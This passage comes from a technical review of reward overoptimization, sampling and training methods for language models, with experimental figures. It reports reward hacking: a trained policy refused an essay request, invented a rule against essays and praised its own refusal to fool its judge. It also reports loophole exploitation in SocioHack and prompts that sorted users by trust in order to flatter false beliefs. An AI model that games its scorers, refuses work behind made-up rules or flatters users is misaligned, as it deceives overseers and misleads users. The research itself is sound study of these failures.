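No weaker fixed penalty matched the resets, although in theory one should have. Each round of ideal training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/w), where w is the penalty weight, so i rounds multiply it by exp(i · score/w). A single run with the weight w/i would produce the same policy. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the resets' advantage to long rounds of training, which let the policy settle where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. They found that the proxy was more accurate there.

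Their other experiments also suggest that a KL penalty does more than mimic early stopping. On a set of general instructions, they stopped every run at its highest training win rate, and a 3-billion-parameter model still did better with the penalty (53% wins) than without it (44%). However, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the final outputs, so this comparison had no independent judge.

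Whether the penalty helps depends on how badly the scorer can misjudge answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a weak AI judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. The penalty hurt a smaller model trained on a rule that checked answers and formatting, lowering its accuracy from 52% to 44%.

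*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a reason for such harm. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy's mix of good and bad answers among those the scorer accepts. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. In one of the paper's tests it was worse, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Small differences between curves like these deserve little weight. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted the reward model's score against the final KL divergence for many penalty weights. The score did not rise steadily with divergence, which the paper attributes to training noise. Ackermann's gap of 16 points is large compared with most differences between training methods, but Gao found no measurable effect and could have missed a modest one.

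### Retraining the proxy along the way

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what would happen if developers collected new comparisons during training. Suppose they divide the distance d into k equal stretches and train a new proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stretch contributes (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)). The total is

true score = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

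so the extra gain is β · d · log k. With the made-up coefficients above and d = 4.48, the distance of the single-round peak, two rounds add 0.43, three add 0.69 and four add 0.87. Each new round brings less than the one before. The loss from noise, which lowers α, stays as it was.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with PPO, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter model for the true scores. They also plotted true score against measured KL divergence. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth in every variant. For most variants, the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample.

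The slowdown fits the logarithm in the formula, but the experiment doesn't test the formula precisely, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last one. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the base policy each round was more robust, because policies that had exploited an early proxy often failed to recover.

### Methods without a separate scorer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model or rollouts. It relies on the formula for the tilted policy, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of that formula and rearranging gives

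score(y) = w · log [ p(y) / p_base(y) ] + constant

where w is again the penalty weight. Any policy therefore implies a score for every answer. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can adjust the policy directly until its implied scores predict people's choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs even though there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which penalize wrong predictions differently. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights for each. Their stand-in for the true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

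The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, even though they had not yet seen any comparison twice. The smallest policy moved furthest from the base and overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was the most stable method, and with the largest policy it showed little or no decline.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm that the true score peaks, but not which of the two formulas describes it.

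Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which leave much of the policy undetermined. In their smallest example there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The best fit gives those two answers equal implied scores, and no comparison includes the third. Suppose the base policy writes the third answer 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A policy that writes the third answer 98% of the time and splits the rest evenly still fits the data perfectly, even though it is 4.4 nats from the base.

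### Setting the KL budget from the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that training proxies on more comparisons improved the true score, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

Aouad and colleagues proved a limit under which the gain in true score grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

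The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model for the true scores and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The base policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The team paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt and varied the total number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by using more of the prompts. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They tried values of n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats) and recorded the highest average true score at any n.

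They fitted this peak with a straight line in √log M and compared it with straight lines in three other functions of M. The table gives the share of the variation that each one explains, for the settings with a full set of published figures that differ most:

| Proxy and labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
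| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion, exact labels | tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The noisy labels imitate human inconsistency, and about a third of them differed from the exact ones. The peak clearly grows much more slowly than √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because the two are almost proportional over this range. The data don't distinguish them for the smallest proxy, but √log M fits significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

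Tilting stands in for reinforcement learning in this experiment, but it trains no policy. Aouad and colleagues reweighted the same 8,192 answers per prompt with the tilted policy's formula. Reweighting can move at most log 8,192 = 9.0 nats from the original distribution, whereas reinforcement learning regularly moves 20 or 30. It also leaves out all the ways real training falls short of the ideal policy. The agreement between tilting and best-of-n shows that the formula doesn't depend on the exact rule for picking among sampled answers. They leave tests on trained policies to future work.

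They advise setting the budget K near log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The share p expresses how much a comparison made for one prompt reveals about another. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, pM is 300 and the budget is log 300 = 5.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 815. A p ten times larger would raise the budget to 8.0 nats (n of about 8,200), and one ten times smaller would lower it to 3.4 nats (n of about 80).

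The value of p isn't known for real datasets, and the paper treats it as a stylized quantity without estimating it. The theory also leaves a wide gap between the upper limit on the gain, which uses log(1 + 2pM), and the procedure that provably gets close to it, which uses only log(p√(2M)). The lower figure arises because the procedure compares every pair within a small group of answers, so 300,000 comparisons can rank only 774 answers. With that many comparisons and p = 1/10, the upper limit corresponds to 11.0 nats and the procedure to 4.3. The fits don't narrow this gap because they describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

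A developer who has found the best budget for the current data by experiment can still use the logarithm without knowing p. The advice implies that ten times as many comparisons would justify raising that budget by only about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many draws.

### When the stand-in is wrong

A synthetic true score lets researchers measure how far a proxy departs from the model it imitates, but not how far that model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy shares a mistake with the model it imitates, an answer that exploits the mistake counts as an improvement, so the experiment may underestimate overoptimization.

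*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a constant bias, such as always scoring two points too high, shifts the whole curve up or down but can't make the true score fall while the proxy score rises. Gao, Liu and Ackermann all observed that pattern, which is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap between the two scores at any one moment. But this argument doesn't cover a bias that grows as the policy changes.

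Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they let the small judges reason before giving a rating. The policies' true scores no longer collapsed, but rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. Judged by the scores alone, overoptimization had disappeared. The team then read the outputs of a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The 120-billion-parameter judge gave this response the top score of 9. All 100 outputs the team inspected used the same strategy.

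The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the experiment. GPT-4.1 compares answers in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, and on the creative writing section the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The team had already instructed the gpt-oss judge to look out for adversarial answers, and rewriting its instructions several more times didn't help.

Gao and colleagues expected that more capable policies might one day actively manipulate their scorers, and warned that their formulas might then break down. They said their own models were too weak for such manipulation. The policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b had only 8 billion parameters.

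Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict what happened in training. On a fixed set of answers, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the large judge slightly more closely than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect). Yet training against the non-reasoning judge made the large judge's scores collapse, while training against the reasoning judge produced answers that fooled the large judge. Agreement on answers from before training is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the answers that selection will find.

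Experimenters can avoid the problem when a program can check the result. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained models to operate a computer, using AI judges to supply the reward and the rule-based checks of the OSWorld benchmark as the true score. Over 75 training steps with a judge called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but by only 5.1 according to the true score. With the paper's own judge, the figures were 13.7 and 9.5. The true pass rate was still rising in both cases, so neither is overoptimization, but a developer who saw only CUAJudge's verdicts would have overestimated the improvement about sixfold.

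## Experiments that give training, sampling and prompt search the same task

When a program can check answers, researchers can measure the effect of training by counting how many answers per problem they must draw from the base model to solve as many problems as the trained model solves with one. They can also give prompt search the same task and scorer. Training does better in some of these experiments and worse in others, depending largely on what each method was allowed to use.

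### Measuring training in draws

The usual statistic is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability a, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − a)^k. To estimate it, researchers draw a larger number of answers, N, and count the right ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the N include a right one:

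pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The last step is to average over all the problems.

If the checker makes no mistakes, best-of-k returns a right answer whenever at least one of the k draws is right, so its accuracy equals pass@k. A trained model's effective n is therefore the k at which the base model's pass@k equals the trained model's pass@1.

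*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to work this out. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with the GRPO algorithm. They then drew 512 answers each from the base and trained models for each of 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The values in the third column below are interpolated from the base model's results at the values of k they report.

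| Draws from the trained model | Problems solved | Base draws that solve as many | Base draws per trained draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | about 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 29.6% | about 13 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 39.4% | about 41 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 51.9% | about 122 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 57.1% | about 181 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 61.4% | about 251 | 1.0 |

One answer from the trained four-billion-parameter model is equivalent to about 3.5 from its base model, and one from the trained eight-billion-parameter model to about 4.5. The four-billion ratio overstates the benefit of training, because the trained model writes answers twice as long (6,504 tokens against 3,248). For the same amount of text, its advantage is less than twofold.

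An effective n of 3.5 is far below LawrenceC's 10¹³ draws, but that is the number needed to match reinforcement learning's KL divergence, not its accuracy. Some of that divergence can come from lost variety. Zhang's trained model produced 3.2 distinct openings in 16 answers, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

The average also hides large differences between problems. Training that raises the success rate on a problem from 40% to 50% has an effective n of 1.4 there, while training that raises it from 1% to 50% has an effective n of 69. All these figures depend on having a perfect checker when the model is used. With a faulty checker, the base model might never match the trained model, however many samples it draws.

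### Why the base model catches up

The last column of the table falls to 1 because the base model eventually solves as many problems as the trained one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models usually overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version at k = 128.

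Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Its pass@1 averages 15% and its pass@256 averages 86%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 triples to 45%, but pass@256 drops to 50%.

At large k, a model may get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound derivation for five of the base model's six clear cases, and for four of the trained model's six. Luck is a smaller concern in their programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests. The base models caught up with the trained models there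 too.

They also compared six training algorithms. On new problems of the same kind, each trained model's pass@1 was 42 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. During one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A run with a small KL penalty, which could be expected to preserve the base model's variety, reached a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than the run without one.

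In a smaller test, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always took its most likely token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%.

### What training costs best-of-n

The lost variety matters to developers who draw many answers from a trained model. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model to raise the share of software tests that its programs passed. On the CodeContests benchmark, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. A developer able to draw 128 programs per problem and test them all would have done slightly better without the training.

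Ordinary training maximizes the average score of a single answer, so it gives no extra weight to preserving rare successes. Increasing a problem's success rate a by a small amount increases its pass@k by k · (1 − a)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 1, this factor is 1 on every problem. For k = 128, it is 0.19 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 113 on one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Someone who plans to draw 128 answers should care almost entirely about improving on the harder problem, but ordinary training weights equal gains on the two problems equally.

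Bagirov and colleagues changed the training reward to match best-of-k sampling. For each answer, their method takes the best score in every group of k answers that includes it, and rewards the answer in proportion to the average of those best scores. Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. The averages are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.67 and 1. The answer that scored 0.5 is now a third of the way from the lowest reward to the highest instead of halfway, so training concentrates more on the best answer. The method improved the expected best score among k answers by up to 3.7 points over other training methods.

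### Getting the gain without training

If training mostly makes existing answers more likely, better sampling might do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling. This makes likely answers more likely and needs no external scorer. It can be written as

p(y)^α = p(y) · exp((α − 1) · log p(y))

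which is the formula for the tilted policy, with the model's own log-probability as the score and a penalty weight of 1/(α − 1). With α = 4, the weight is 1/3.

This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 40% of the time and word B 60% of the time. A is always followed by the same ending, and B by one of three equally likely endings. Squaring the probabilities of the first words gives B a 69% chance. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives A a 57% chance, because the answer starting with A is the most likely one.

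Nobody can list every possible answer in order to rescale the probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the two versions are. They compared this with GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
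|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling nearly matches training for both Qwen models, but lowering the temperature alone closes between half and two-thirds of the gap between the base and trained models, with no extra computation. The comparison with Phi is of little use because its training barely worked, and GRPO lowered its score on a programming test from 21.3% to 13.4%.

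Power sampling also generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, although *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that is more than ten times faster.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) later found, in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, that these samplers don't get close to their target distribution with a realistic amount of compute. They got most of the gains with a simple form of best-of-n that keeps the most probable drafts. When they trained a model to match the target distribution much more closely, the improvements were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. The benefit seems to come from choosing text to which the model already assigns high probability, and the exact formula matters little.

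Zhang and colleagues then tried power sampling on harder problems. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training across three pairs of models, measured against the base model sampled at a moderately low temperature. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain over always taking the most likely token, and the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A model's own confidence is a useful scorer when its most likely answer is usually right, which isn't the case on AIME.

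### Answers the base model practically never gives

The base model's success at large k suggests why it is hard for training to add anything, though it doesn't prove that training never can. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, all eight rollouts in a group will fail 99.2% of the time.

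Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by adding a teacher's worked solutions to the training. In each of three rounds, they drew up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then trained it to imitate the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and afterwards ran reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain comes from the teacher, since imitation can introduce an approach that the model would hardly ever have sampled.

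Stronger evidence for reinforcement learning itself comes from models that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of steps allowed in each. On tasks that required gathering several pieces of information in sequence, the trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, so no number of base model attempts in the tested range would have matched it. On simpler tasks, the curves resembled those in Yue's experiments. Imitation training on the same data lowered results on the sequential tasks, which suggests that the trained model's gains came from its own exploration.

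Longer training may also help with ordinary mathematics. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from formatting answers correctly. Another 2,000 training steps after the apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking that ignored the format, so this later gain was in reasoning. However, the experiment doesn't show that the base model couldn't have solved the same problems.

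### Finding loopholes with equal budgets

The experiments described so far reward right answers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded models for scoring well under rules that contain loopholes. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, with later amendments removed. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds.

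The model reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model identifies the actions in the plan, simulates their consequences and calculates a score. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system writes a new rule, or patch, that closes it.

Each method had 60 rollouts per rule system:

- Best-of-n drew all 60 plans from the unmodified model at once, without seeing any patches.
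- Iterated prompting showed the same model the growing list of patches before each new batch.
- Evolutionary search had a language model combine and alter high-scoring plans. It borrowed a method for improving prompts, but here the method worked on the plans themselves.
- Reinforcement learning saw the patches and also updated the model's weights after each of ten batches of six.

Recall is the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited. Precision is the share of plans that exploited a known loophole. The last column averages recall over all 72 systems.

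| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional | Recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| Best-of-n | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% | 53% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% | 55% |
| Iterated prompting | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% | 46% |

Over all 72 systems, reinforcement learning leads evolutionary search by about one point. It clearly leads on the historical rules but comes third on the fictional systems. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the fictional systems' planted loopholes, which leave little to find after the first discovery, whereas real regulations have several weaknesses that interact.

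Recall counts a loophole if any of the 60 plans found it, so it is closer to pass@60 than to the accuracy of a single answer. The patches probably keep the trained model from repeating whatever worked, since a plan that reuses a closed loophole gets no reward. Yue's results suggest that such repetition might otherwise lower its recall. Patches alone were not enough for high recall, since iterated prompting had the same kind of list and found the fewest known loopholes.

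The gap in scores could be much larger than the gap in recall. In a simulation of social-media engagement, iterated prompting reached a maximum score of 720, and reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that. This is the study's most extreme result, and it comes from one environment, where points accumulate with the number of views. The ratio depends heavily on how the designers set the points, so it is weaker evidence than recall for ranking the methods.

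A language model also matched plans to loopholes, but its results agreed with those of human annotators in 93 of 100 sampled cases. Four other open models trained in the same way found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model.

### Penalties and KL anchoring in SocioHack

Liu and colleagues tried to suppress the loopholes by multiplying every penalty in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first exploit but barely changed how many loopholes the model found in the end, because they don't lower the score of a plan that avoids the penalized events.

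They also tested changes to the training method on three of the historical systems, where unrestricted training found 70% of known loopholes:

| Change to training | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| KL penalty, five weights from 0.001 to 0.5 | 67% to 73% |
| Reward for varied output, three strengths | 63% to 73% |
| Resetting the trained add-on weights every three steps | 67% |
| Sampling temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.3 | 57% |

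The KL penalty had no consistent effect. Recall was slightly higher at its strongest setting than with no penalty, but with only three systems, differences of a few points are probably noise. The effect was likely weak because the base model could already find many of the loopholes. Best-of-n found 54% of the historical ones with no training, and a penalty for moving away from the base model can't remove behaviour that the base model already shows. Lowering the temperature worked best, but it did so by making the plans less varied, which would also make good legitimate plans harder to find.

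Liu and colleagues ran five systems for 100 iterations instead of 10. Most of the top scores came early, but the model found new loopholes throughout. Some later plans followed the wording of the patches but kept the same underlying exploit.

### When prompt search wins

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the opposite ranking in *GEPA*. Their prompt search program, also called GEPA, learns from written feedback. It runs the current system on a few tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any text the scorer produces, such as compiler error messages. A language model uses this information to diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

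Choosing which prompt to rewrite next is also a selection step. Always picking the prompt with the highest average score can leave the search stuck on small variations of one idea, so GEPA picks at random from the prompts that score best on at least one validation task, favouring those that are best on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in the search if it solves a task the others don't.

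Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, including mathematics, following instructions, and answering questions that require several searches. With the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, while GEPA used as few as about 700. GEPA improved on the starting prompts by an average of 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimizer. GEPA's advantage holds on held-out questions, so the inflated score from picking the best prompt can't fully explain it.

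The optimized prompts are long and specific. In a question-answering system, the starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's version includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, an instruction to look for related documents that are still missing, and examples. With training, the model would have to learn the same strategy from thousands of scores.

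### Exploits that people can read

Prompt search produces text, so people can inspect what it has learned. Researchers tested how useful this is by running prompt search (GEPA) and reinforcement learning against the same deliberately flawed scorers in three settings. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded following the hint. In the second, the scorer rewarded agreeing with false beliefs, but only when the user seemed to trust AI uncritically. In the third, a model had to build chains of words and critique its own work, and admitting a flaw could lower its grade.

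The researchers compared prompted and trained models that exploited the scorer about equally often. They checked whether the optimized prompt described the exploit and whether the trained model's written reasoning mentioned it. In all three settings, most prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently. In the second setting, one prompt told the model to sort users into sceptics and believers and treat them differently, but the trained model's reasoning very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust.

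They then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions from the prompt and keep the rest, which they call sanitizing. In general the proxy score fell, the true score rose and the exploit became less common, though it didn't always disappear. In the setting about false beliefs, leaving in an instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" was enough to make the model endorse some of the users' ideas.

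This result is probably a best case for prompts. The researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning first, so the trained model often had little to write down. A prompt also doesn't need to mention an exploit that the model already uses without instructions. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as training did, though showing GEPA examples of the trained model's answers closed part of that gap.

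### Why the rankings differ

When a program fails to compile, GEPA passes the error message to a model that already understands such messages, while GRPO uses only the failing grade. Prompt search should therefore do best when failures come with useful explanations. Written feedback doesn't always help, though. In SocioHack, iterated prompting received written patches, which describe only what no longer works and not what might work instead.

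The budgets also leave out some of the computation. Counting rollouts favours GEPA, because its total excludes the calls to the model that rewrites the prompts. Over enough questions, it also favours training over best-of-n, because training happens once and best-of-n draws extra answers for every question. Suppose a training run takes 24,000 rollouts and the resulting model has an effective n of 3.5. Matching it with the base model takes 2.5 extra draws per question, so if all answers are the same length, training uses less compute in total after 9,600 questions. A long prompt falls between training and best-of-n, because the search takes little compute but the model has to process the extra instructions every time.

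The methods also differ in which behaviours they can produce. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a trained model's advantage over its base model on AIME they could reproduce with simple interventions. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, 35% of the gain from training. A prompt could plausibly have a similar effect.

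Most of the remaining gain came from choices later in the answer. The researchers ran both models together and used the trained model's preferred token at the positions where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the total. This recovered 90% of the gain. It also kept more of the base model's variety and solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

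Fixed rules couldn't reproduce those later choices. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, often just before checking its work, so Zhang and colleagues inserted the word into the base model's answers at places where the two models often differed. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when writing "Wait" was useful, while the rule interrupted reasoning that was going well. A written instruction is more flexible because the model can interpret it in context, but the model still has to recognize the right moment.

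## Experiments on beam search and other step-by-step search

Translation systems were using beam search by the late 1990s, and experiments with it there gave some of the earliest evidence that stronger selection can make results worse. Their scorer was the model's own probability for the text. The true score was usually BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

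### Wider beams, worse translations

In the statistical systems that preceded neural networks, a wider beam usually improved translations, though by less and less. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reports that in neural systems, quality peaked at some width and then fell for almost all of the eight language pairs tested. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the translation moved the best width to between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped beyond that, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) named the problem and put the usual turning point at a width of 5.

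Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested what happens when the search always finds the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a text's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. That made exact search feasible, if slow, for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test:

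| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (width 1) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the output with the highest proxy score, and even a beam width of 100 missed it for 54% of sentences. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) therefore argues that the worse results from wide beams, which others called a curse, are better seen as evidence that narrow beams help.

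An empty translation can be more probable than a good one even if the model gives it a probability of only 1 in 10,000. A good 20-word translation whose words each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A search for the most probable text would always return the empty one here, though sampling would almost never do so. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

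Most of the damage came from length. Stahlberg and Byrne reran the exact search on about half of the test set, allowing only translations of the same length as the one beam search had found. With this limit, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search.

### Why the most probable text can be bad

Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the problem to the model, but *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) attributed it to the goal of finding the single most probable text. Random samples from translation models matched real translations on various statistics, while beam search's output did not. The most probable translations held so little of the total probability that which one ranked first was essentially arbitrary.

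Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad most probable output. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad text has a probability of ε/10. Each bad text is therefore more probable than any good abstract unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If there are only 20 good answers, as when translating a short sentence, each good answer is more probable than any bad one as long as ε is below one third.

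The same thing happens in general-purpose language models. Using exact search, Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable answer from LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. When the original model's most probable answer wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. A model's own probability is thus a better scorer when a prompt has few correct answers. This may be partly why Karan and Du's sampler, which favours probable text, worked as well as it did on mathematics.

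*Salute the Classic* (2024) gives limited evidence that the beam search problem may not apply to translation with large language models. With a Llama 2 translator, a beam of width 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, against 39.2 for sampling at a low temperature, while scores on a measure of meaning barely differed (83.9 against 83.5). A width of 5 was also close to the best setting for many older systems, so this comparison doesn't show much about wide beams.

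### Beam search with a reward model

Later systems replaced the model's own probability with a step-level reward model, which scores a solution after every step. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, compared this kind of beam search with best-of-n. Their 2024 experiments used 500 competition problems and a version of Google's PaLM 2, which is now far out of date. The reward model estimated how likely the base policy was to reach the right answer from each point. Beam search drew N candidates per step and continued from the best 4 or the best √N, with N up to 256. Best-of-n drew N whole solutions and scored them with the same reward model.

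Beam search did better at small budgets. Its lead shrank as N grew, and at large budgets it fell behind best-of-n. The average concealed opposite trends, which appeared when the researchers sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base policy solved them:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not.
- On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n.
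- On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

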